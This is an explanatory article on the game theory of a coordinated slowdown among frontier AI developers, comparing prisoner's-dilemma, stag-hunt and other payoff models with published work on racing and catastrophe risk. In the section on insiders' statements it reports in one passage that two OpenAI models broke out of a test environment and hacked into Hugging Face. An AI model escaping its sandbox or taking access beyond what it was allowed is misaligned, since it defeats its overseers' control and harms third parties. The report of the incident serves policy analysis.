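# The prisoner's dilemma in a slowdown among a few frontier AI developers: defection payoffs, coalition size and conditional pledges

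## The developers, the slowdown and the game

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. There are only a few. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind) lead, and Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are some months behind. During 2026 leaders and senior staff at several of these companies argued publicly that AI may soon advance faster than anyone can make it safe. They also said that no company could accept the consequences of slowing down alone.

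A slowdown, or pacing, is a deliberate cut in the rate at which AI capabilities advance. A pause cuts that rate to zero. Whether a few competitors could agree on a slowdown and keep to it is a problem for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### How far apart the developers stand

Leads among the developers are much shorter than three years, a margin that would let a company pause for one year and still be ahead. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached the top of the index in November with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then placed second with 62, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model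 in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Neon placed third with 61. It was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

The research group Epoch AI keeps a similar measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scores convert roughly into time. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is worth a little under four weeks. In the group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. A few weeks earlier, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in the same newsletter. The table compares each developer with the model that led at the time; the scores for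 Meta and xAI date from July.

| Developer | Model | Score | Leader at the time | Gap in points | Gap in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 174 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (November) | 169 | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | 5 | about 4 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 166 | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | 154.3 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 8.2 | about 7 |
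| xAI | Grok 4.5 (July) | 153.9 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 8.6 | about 7 |

These distances are rough. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159 to 166, so a three-point gap may not be real. The order also changes with the test. On Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, Stanford HAI (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of one another in March. A model with a 25-point lead wins about 54 votes in 100. By 22 November, Google held the first three places and Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth, 16 points behind the leader, according to 杨 (2026) in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, an article for the Chinese outlet DoNews. Meta and xAI are therefore competitors too. Chinese developers are also close. Epoch AI estimates that their models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

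Models also hold the lead only briefly. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year from March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Counting by model, though, makes the companies look more evenly matched than they were. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI held first place from December 2025 to June 2026 as its new models repeatedly overtook its older ones.

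All of this concerns released models. In July OpenAI disclosed an unreleased research system more capable than its newest public model (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Each developer knows its own position better than it knows its rivals', which will matter for any agreement that depends on developers observing one another.

### What "slowing down" can mean

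People use the word for at least four different measures, and they don't slow the same thing.

A developer can give less computing power ("compute") to research that makes models more capable, and use the chips for safety work or for serving customers instead. Progress continues, but with fewer experiments. The slowdown can range from slight to a near halt.

A training cap limits how much compute a developer may use to build a model. Training runs below the cap are unaffected, and better methods can still get more capability from the same compute, so the cap slows progress only to the extent that progress depends on larger training runs.

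A third measure is to test each finished model for a set time before using it to help build the next. This delay is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of the work of designing and training their successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar "speed limit" on models that can improve themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Amodei judged it easier to negotiate than a full pause, reasoning that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage.

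Later release is the weakest of the four. A developer that keeps a finished model from customers loses revenue, but its researchers can still use that model to build a better one. Nolan reported that in the summer of 2026 US officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The measure did not require OpenAI to train its next model more slowly. Under the definition above, a late release counts as a slowdown only if work on the next model slows too.

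The game depends on which slowdown measure is chosen, because each requires a developer to give up something different. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that pacing does not mean stopping, and describes it as accepting the cost of things like monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). A company might accept that cost even if no other company did, but refuse a six-month halt unless everyone joined.

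### The problem as insiders put it

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argue that society may need a way to gain time, because the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and if they succeed, capabilities could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and that nobody yet has the technical or governance tools to slow the whole frontier at once. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

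The signatories' request is modest, since they do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they want the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself.

An early version had 1,171 signatories, and by 2 August Willison (2026) was quoting 1,324. The signatories include Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. None of the first twenty signatories listed is from xAI. The signatories commit themselves rather than their companies, although Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety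 slowdown*.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI who signed the statement, wrote that going slower would provide much-needed time but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Another signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, thought the statement was valuable because it created common knowledge. Each company learns that the others see the problem, and that the others know it sees the problem too. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

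One event from that same month doesn't fit neatly with the premise that nobody can stop alone. Two of OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training. It did so without waiting for a rival to do the same. The premise is more plausible for a slowdown long enough to let competitors pass, though such a slowdown need not be very long when leads are only a few months.

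Axios called the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", a precise claim that may be wrong. Checking it takes a little game theory.

### A game for two developers

The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story that the mathematician Albert Tucker told in 1950. Police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept silent than if both confessed.

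The players are two developers, A and B. Each chooses between two strategies, slowing down and racing, without knowing what the other will choose. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, all things considered.

The numbers here are invented. Suppose the commercial contest between A and B is worth 10 in all. At equal speeds, each can expect 5. If one races while the other slows down, the racer can expect 8 and the other 2. Suppose also that each developer that races creates a danger of accidents and misuse, which lowers each developer's payoff by 2. If both slow down, each gets 5. If A races alone, A gets 8 − 2 = 6 and B gets 2 − 2 = 0. If both race, each gets 5 − 4 = 1. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each pair.

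| | B slows down | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A slows down** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists have standard letters for the four payoffs:

- T, the temptation payoff, is what a developer gets by racing while its rival slows down (6).
- R is the payoff from joint restraint (5).
- P is the payoff from a joint race (1).
- S is what a developer gets from restraint alone (0).

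If B slows down, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 5 if both had slowed down.

Both developers racing is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A developer that switched to restraint would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 5 to 6 by racing.

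If A races, it gains 3 at B's expense in the contest but loses 2 to the added danger, for a net gain of 1. B loses the same 3 and also loses 2 to the danger, for a total loss of 5. When both race, each gains 1 from its own choice and loses 5 from the other's, a net loss of 4. This happens even if neither is reckless or badly informed. Talking beforehand would not change the outcome, since a developer that had promised to slow down would still do better by breaking its word.

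A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, and the payoffs in the table have that order (6 > 5 > 1 > 0). The insiders' complaint contains only two of the three inequalities. "We would all be safer if everyone slowed down" amounts to R > P, and "Nobody can afford to slow down alone" amounts to P > S. The complaint leaves out whether T is larger than R, which determines what a developer would do if it were confident that its rivals were holding back. If R is larger, the game is a stag hunt, in which restraint is the best reply to restraint, and the developers mainly need assurance about one another. Axios' description of the dilemma, that joint restraint may be safer and lone restraint risks defeat, fits both games equally well.

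Even in a true prisoner's dilemma, the players may be able to cooperate, for example through credible commitment, a promise that a player will have good reason to keep because breaking it would bring a penalty or has become impossible. Suppose a regulator fined any developer that raced, and the fine reduced the developer's payoff by 2. Racing would then bring 4 instead of 6 against a restrained rival, and −1 instead of 1 against a racing one, so slowing down would be the better choice in both cases.

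Repetition can also help players cooperate. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times, and each cares about its total payoff, usually giving later rounds less weight. Developers that release new models every few months are in a roughly similar position.

In a repeated game, developers can use a trigger strategy, which means holding back until someone is seen to defect (to race while the others hold back) and racing from then on. A developer that defects against a rival using this strategy gets 6 instead of 5 in the first round, then 1 instead of 5 in every later round. Defecting leaves it worse off if the rival notices quickly and the later rounds count for enough. The threat of retaliation does not deter a developer that could win the contest for good with one round of racing.

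The payoffs in this example are invented, so it doesn't settle what real developers would do. If each racer added a danger of 4 instead of 2, racing alone would bring 4, less than the 5 from joint restraint, and neither developer would want to race. The first question is therefore what the true payoffs are. There are also at least five frontier developers, not two, and one that stays outside an agreement can profit from the restraint of those inside it. The second question is how many developers an agreement can hold before one of them gains by leaving. Finally, the developers' leaders mostly offer to slow down if the others do, so the third question is what such a conditional promise adds to what each company would have done anyway.

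## Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt: how the risk of catastrophe changes the game

In the earlier example, a developer that raced alone gained 3 in the contest and lost 2 to the danger it created, so it did better by racing. If the danger is a chance of catastrophe, simple algebra gives the chance above which a developer no longer benefits from racing against a restrained rival.

### Where the line falls

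Suppose again that A and B are equally capable. If only one of them races, it wins. If both race, each wins half the time. The payoffs depend on three quantities:

- q is the chance that the winner's system causes a catastrophe, which would ruin both developers.
- W is the value of winning safely, which for a company comes mainly from revenue and market position.
- D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe.

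Joint restraint counts as zero. A developer that loses a race with a safe ending gets −W.

If A races while B slows down, A gets W with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q. A's expected payoff is (1 − q)W − qD. Racing beats joint restraint only if this is above zero, which means that W must be larger than q(W + D), or

q < W/(W + D).

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (D = W), the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if D is nine times W, and to 1% if D is 99 times W.

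The comparison changes if B races. If A slows down, it gets −(1 − q)W − qD, because it either loses the contest or suffers the catastrophe. If A races too, it gets −qD, because its chances of winning and losing cancel out. Racing is better by (1 − q)W, however large D is, because A faces the same risk of catastrophe either way.

The table gives the four payoffs for W = 10 and D = 90, at one level of risk below the 10% threshold and one above it.

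| Payoff | q = 5% | q = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T (racing alone) | 5 | −10 |
| R (joint restraint) | 0 | 0 |
| P (joint race) | −4.5 | −18 |
| S (restraint alone) | −14 | −26 |

At a 5% risk of catastrophe, a developer does best by defecting while the others cooperate (T), followed by mutual cooperation (R), mutual defection (P) and cooperating while the others defect (S). This order, T > R > P > S, makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At a 20% risk, R is larger than T, and the game is a stag hunt.

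Two other games, deadlock and harmony, also matter here. In deadlock, both developers race and prefer that to slowing down together. In harmony, each developer does best by slowing down whatever its rival does, so neither needs an agreement.

| Game | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Outcome both prefer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | race | race | joint restraint |
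| Stag hunt | slow down | race | joint restraint |
| Deadlock | race | race | joint race |
| Harmony | slow down | slow down | joint restraint |

The objection that AI may not be a prisoner's dilemma goes back at least to *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), which compares three games. In an ordinary arms race, a player loses 1 by building weapons but takes 10 from the other by building alone, so each does best to build whatever the other does. In what Grace calls the suicide race, any building destroys everything, so nobody has a reason to build even if someone else does. The "safety-or-suicide race" lies in between. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses 10, and otherwise the arms race goes on as before. On average, building alone brings −1, not building while the other builds brings −10, and building together brings −6, so each player does best by copying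 the other, as in a stag hunt.

With Grace's other numbers held fixed, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of catastrophe is below 45%, a stag hunt from 45% to 90%, and a harmony game above 90%. Grace acknowledged that the numbers were invented, and they support the modest conclusion that nobody should take the arms race for granted. In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace instead compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because someone else might sprint less carefully.

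The fact that companies are racing is weak evidence of what their incentives are. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, gives the example of chess champions, who could play chess all day at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Companies would race in a prisoner's dilemma, in a deadlock and in a stag hunt without trust, and they might also race because they had misjudged the risk.

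### How much trust a stag hunt needs

When the risk is above the threshold, joint restraint is stable once it exists, but a joint race remains stable too. A's best choice depends on b, its confidence that B will slow down.

By racing instead of slowing down, A always gains (1 − q)W in the contest. Against a restrained rival, it wins a race that would otherwise not happen. Against a racing rival, it turns a certain loss into an even chance. The extra danger, qD, counts only if B slows down, because otherwise B creates that danger anyway. A should therefore slow down if b × qD is larger than (1 − q)W, or

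b > (1 − q)W/(qD).

With D = 9W, the required confidence falls quickly as the risk rises:

| q | Confidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |

These figures are an illustration. Nobody has measured W or D, and a different ratio would move every row.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the same reasoning to a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They call the game a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, joint restraint brings each state 10, racing alone brings 2, a joint race brings 1 and restraint alone brings 0. A state should then hold back if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will too. They conclude that verification "could be far from perfect" and still be enough. That conclusion depends on the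 wide gap they assume between joint restraint and a joint race. If joint restraint were only slightly better than racing alone, verification would have to be very good.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) also assumes a shared catastrophe but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Its players are already racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the cognitive work people can. Each compares deploying first with letting the other deploy first. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out.

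Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the winner takes the whole prize. Deploying first then beats following if the prize is worth more than 12.5, whatever the size of the catastrophe. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds 37.5 (for a catastrophic loss of 100) or 262.5 (for a loss of 1,000). Tan calls the range between 12.5 and this higher threshold the "suicide region". Players in it deploy at an expected loss, and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

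Tan's mathematics is compatible with the stag hunt, since it covers the case b = 0, where racing was also the best reply in the simple model. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default, so the disagreement is over whether a rival would ever stop, which depends partly on what each side can see of the other.

One experiment suggests that people respond more to their rival than to the level of risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own chance of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. Behaviour did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% versions. Participants were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so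 or if they had fallen behind.

The experiment does not test a stag hunt directly. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, and the payoffs in each round formed a deadlock, in which players earned 2 each if both played unsafe and 1 each if both played safe. The findings about opponents come from exploratory analysis, after Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses failed. Still, a developer whose staff behaved like these participants would need to see its rivals slow down before slowing down itself, and a more alarming risk estimate might not persuade it to.

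### Two models of rival states

The fullest published models concern governments, but their logic carries over to companies with some changes.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that choose once and simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one country will build AGI, and it gets a larger payoff than the other. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of building it, while a country that alone keeps to the baseline has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both payoffs by c. Both countries know and agree on all of this.

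By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of coming first by ½ − x, so its gain is ½ − x times the gap between the first and second payoffs. If the gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is a stag hunt, a type of coordination game. For example, if the first country gets 10, the second gets nothing, and x = 20%, the gain is 0.3 × 10 = 3. These values reproduce the contest in the earlier two-developer example. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if the danger c is 2, but joint restraint is stable if c is 4.

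Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with interim returns until AGI arrives. In this example, the danger is 4 and the gain is 3, so the danger exceeds the gain by 1. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round and each country sticks to one pace, restraint holds as long as accelerating alone earns less than 1 extra per round in the meantime. If the chance is 10%, restraint holds only if the extra is below 0.11. The further off AGI seems, the more the choice depends on interim returns. That is a serious problem for companies, which earn revenue from each new model long before any system could cause a catastrophe.

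*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Winning carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe, C, can be many times larger. The outcome also depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the loser suffers, and how uncertain the technology is.

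For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

Harmony is possible because pausing improves safety somewhat even when the rival races. The state that pauses still has an 18% chance of winning, and its win would be safe. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

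If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of races at equal speed, it would pause on its own once C passed about 1.4. Its rival would keep racing until C reached about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this case "subversion". It suggests that a slowdown among unequal developers could fail because the one behind keeps racing, even when the leader is willing to pause.

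Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest, although they think the room for one is limited today. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but anyone can check the formulas. The inputs are harder to check, and the result depends on the 15% figure and on the assumption that a pause removes the danger completely.

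### How much the premises matter

The simple model assumes that a loser's system does no harm, which is reasonable if the first very powerful system shuts out all later ones. Suppose instead that the loser also finishes its system, and that each system separately has a chance q of causing a catastrophe. If B is already racing, A's choice matters only if B's system turns out safe. Then A gains W by racing but adds an expected loss of qD, so A should slow down once q exceeds W/D, or about 11% if D = 9W. The game is now a stag hunt only when q is between 10% and 11%, and becomes a harmony game above that.

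The earlier two-developer game was never a stag hunt, again because each racer added its own danger. In Abraham and colleagues' model, one accelerating country creates the whole danger, so a joint race stays stable however large c is. The amount of trust a slowdown needs therefore depends on how much danger each additional racer adds.

A developer that falls behind may also be able to make the winner safer. Grace built a spreadsheet model in which half of one side's safety work helps the other. In one example, misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the opponent puts everything into speed. A player who puts everything into safety cuts its chance of coming first from 50% to zero, but this is still its best choice. Grace did not trust the model very far, but it shows that racing is not always the best response to an opponent who races.

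The game also assumes that the loser of the race does badly. This assumption does not affect the line W/(W + D), because a developer that races against a restrained rival does not expect to lose. It does strongly affect the required confidence. With W = 10, D = 90 and q = 20%, a developer whose payoff is −10 for losing without a catastrophe needs 44% confidence that its rival will show restraint. If that payoff is 0, 29% is enough. If it is −50, perhaps because the company would fail, the developer needs 71%.

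*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that universal acceleration is the only equilibrium even when the risk of catastrophe is included, partly because falling behind looks certain and immediate while catastrophe looks uncertain and remote. In the simple model, fear of falling behind cannot produce that result by itself, because it raises the trust required without making restraint unstable. Discounting the catastrophe could, because a developer that gives little weight to distant losses has a small D, and restraint is unstable when D is small enough.

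Others doubt that the winner gains so much. In *Against racing to AGI*, which is about states, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing see, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. They then argue that a small lead may not let the winner dominate, because a rival could steal the leading model, sabotage the project or stay close enough to compete. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, and they lower the payoff for a joint race to 1 because of the dangers of a race. Racing alone now only ties with joint restraint. A tie is a weak basis for an agreement, and they warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order. Still, the argument about leads applies well to companies only months apart, and a smaller W lowers the line.

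The premise that joint restraint is worth zero fits a permanent halt better than a slowdown, because developers that slow down together still expect to build advanced systems and compete over them. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two equal states that both pause each keep an even chance of a safe win, and restraint is stable once C exceeds 1.6. If a joint pause were worth nothing, C would have to exceed 5.7, so a slowdown is much easier to sustain when it preserves the prize.

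A slowdown may also leave some of the danger in place. If racing carries a risk of 20% and D is nine times W, joint restraint is stable only if it brings the risk below about 11%. A slowdown that cut the risk from 20% to 15% would leave the developers in a prisoner's dilemma, even though 20% is well above the 10% threshold. The outcome depends on how much risk the slowdown removes, which may be much less than the total risk of AI. If an outsider would win while the developers held back, joint restraint could be worth less than zero, making racing more attractive.

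### When one developer thinks the risk is small

The analysis so far assumes that both developers share one estimate of q. Abraham and colleagues assume the same and list it among their model's limitations. In practice, estimates of the risk differ widely. Amodei and Musk have publicly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while Altman has said only that it is not zero. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as a permanent loss of human control. These figures don't estimate q itself, which concerns the system of a developer that wins a race. But if D is nine times W, the threshold for q is 10%, which is near the middle of the researchers' estimates.

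Suppose A believes that q is 20% and B believes that it is 3%, with W = 10 and D = 90. B expects 7 from racing against a restrained rival and 0 from joint restraint, so B races. A can foresee this and races too, because slowing down alone would be worse. One developer below the line is therefore enough to make both race, which by A's own estimate yields −18.

How to change B's mind depends on whether B prefers a joint race to joint restraint. If losing safely has a payoff of −10, B expects −2.7 from a joint race and would rather have joint restraint, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. B would break a mere promise but could welcome a rule that bound both companies. If losing safely has a payoff of 0, B expects about 2.2 from a joint race and is in a deadlock, so it would refuse even a perfectly enforced agreement. With these payoffs, a developer is in a deadlock if its estimate of q is below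 W/(W + 2D), or about 5%. Such a developer would join only if someone changed its estimate of the risk, paid it, or compelled it.

A developer in that position need not be reckless. If q is 1% and D is nine times W, racing alone brings an expected gain of 0.99W against an expected loss of 0.09W. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, also set out the main reasons to expect little from a slowdown. Safety researchers may need more capable models to study, and those models may do much of the safety research themselves, so slower progress could slow safety work too. Delay also postpones cures and economic growth. Grace adds that it could mean people alive today die just before those benefits arrive.

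This position is weakest in its treatment of D, because a company's leaders may give little weight to losses that fall on everyone else. Racing can then be rational for them at a risk that the public would reject. Their low estimate of q may also be wrong, and the mistake would harm the developers that disagreed too. But high estimates may also be wrong, and game theory cannot determine which estimate is right.

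Worry about the risk can also make a developer race harder. Tan shows that a developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to D times the difference in risk. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sees it in how Amodei, Musk and Altman have justified their companies' work. The premium is larger the worse a developer thinks a catastrophe would be.

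In the simple model, the premium affects A's choice only if B races, because a restrained rival poses no danger for A to avert. Suppose A estimates the risk at 15% from its own system and 25% from B's, with W = 10 and D = 90. A still prefers joint restraint to racing alone, but it needs 71% confidence that B will slow down, compared with 63% if it thought both systems equally risky.

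## What a developer gains by racing while others slow down

So far the value of winning, W, has been a single number, and a developer that raced against a restrained rival was certain to win. In practice, arriving early improves a developer's odds of leading the market but doesn't guarantee it, and part of the danger the developer creates falls on its rivals. Splitting up the temptation payoff shows how much of it comes from the better odds and how much from rivals bearing part of the danger.

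### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the earliest formal model of the trade-off between safety and winning. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's system succeeds, where e is the team's enmity towards the others.

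Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, d, raises its chance of winning by d/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. The cut also adds d to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. In equilibrium these two effects balance, so se/µ = 1/n and s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is 1 − s, or 1 − µ/(en), as long as µ is less than en. It rises with the number of teams because each team's precautions matter only if it wins, and each is less likely to win. If µ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five.

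Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, in which extra teams reduce the danger. It occurs when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins when many teams compete. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, derive the trade-off from limited resources, since a firm cannot spend on safety what it spends on speed. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes into speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), gives the same explanation as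 Tan, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it competed.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Limiting every developer's compute is therefore not always the safer policy in this model.

### A contest over arrival dates

Comparing the sizes of the different incentives requires a quantitative model. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models several developers during a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed share of its compute, x, to capability research and 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

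Compute doubles every six months whether or not a developer races, but quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. At a research share of 50%, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. For other shares, its length in months is

T(x) = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)).

Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only four months, to 22.1 months, because a slower developer does its later work with more compute.

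In the model, the hazard is the chance of catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet. It is higher when systems are more capable and when capability is rising faster, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay therefore gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it also means more months spent with dangerous systems. Without safety learning, extra months would only add danger, and even developers acting together would not slow down. Delay is therefore less valuable if safety research needs more capable AI systems to study in order to progress.

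A catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them. Otherwise, each developer keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a prize. The baseline has three developers and a prize worth 3B, half of the total value at stake.

The odds of winning the prize depend on arrival dates. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by eᵏ, where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and k is the sensitivity of the contest. If k is zero, the prize is a lottery. If k is very large, the first to arrive almost always wins. Gan sets k at 0.075, so a month's lead improves the odds by about 8% and a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5. The formula gives these chances of winning against rivals that are level with one another:

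| Number of developers | No lead | Four months ahead | One year ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 50% | 57% | 71% |
| Three | 33% | 40% | 55% |
| Five | 20% | 25% | 38% |

A year's lead adds roughly 20 percentage points to a developer's chance in each case. The relative gain is larger when there are more developers. The chance rises by about two-fifths with two developers and nearly doubles with five. Four months is roughly the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in November.

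### The price of one more month

Let V be the value of a month, meaning how much total hazard over the takeoff period falls if development takes one month longer. If V is 1%, an extra month raises the chance of survival by about one part in a hundred. Let r be the monthly discount rate, meaning how much less a payoff is worth if it arrives a month later. Gan sets r at 0.25%.

Under a common rule, all developers wait together. The hazard falls by the full V, the payoffs arrive a month later, and nobody's odds of winning change. The extra month is worth accepting if

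V ≥ r.

A developer that waits alone makes only its own system safer, so with N developers the hazard falls by V/N. It still pays r, and it also loses ground in the contest. In the baseline, each developer expects 2B, its own business plus a one-third chance of the prize. A month's delay lowers its chance of winning by 1.67 percentage points, which costs it 0.05B, or 2.5% of what it expects. The general expression for this loss is k(N − 1)p/N, where p is the prize's share of the total value at stake. The developer therefore accepts the month only if V/N is at least r + k(N − 1)p/N. Multiplying by N gives

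V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p.

The right-hand side has three parts, shown here for N = 3, k = 0.075 and p = 0.5.

| Part | Formula | Baseline, % a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest | k(N − 1)p | 7.50 |
| Total | Nr + k(N − 1)p | about 8.3 |

To accept a month of delay, a racing developer requires 33 times as much added safety as a common rule would. Discounting applies in both cases. The racing developer requires more partly because two-thirds of the benefit of its caution goes to the other two developers, which is the hazard externality. Most of the total requirement comes from the contest for the prize. The developers as a group gain nothing from this contest, because somebody wins at any speed and one developer can improve its odds only by reducing the others'.

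### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Developers slow down until the value of a month falls to the level they demand. Gan reports these outcomes for the baseline and some variations:

| Situation | Compute for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
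| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three race, contest half as sensitive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |

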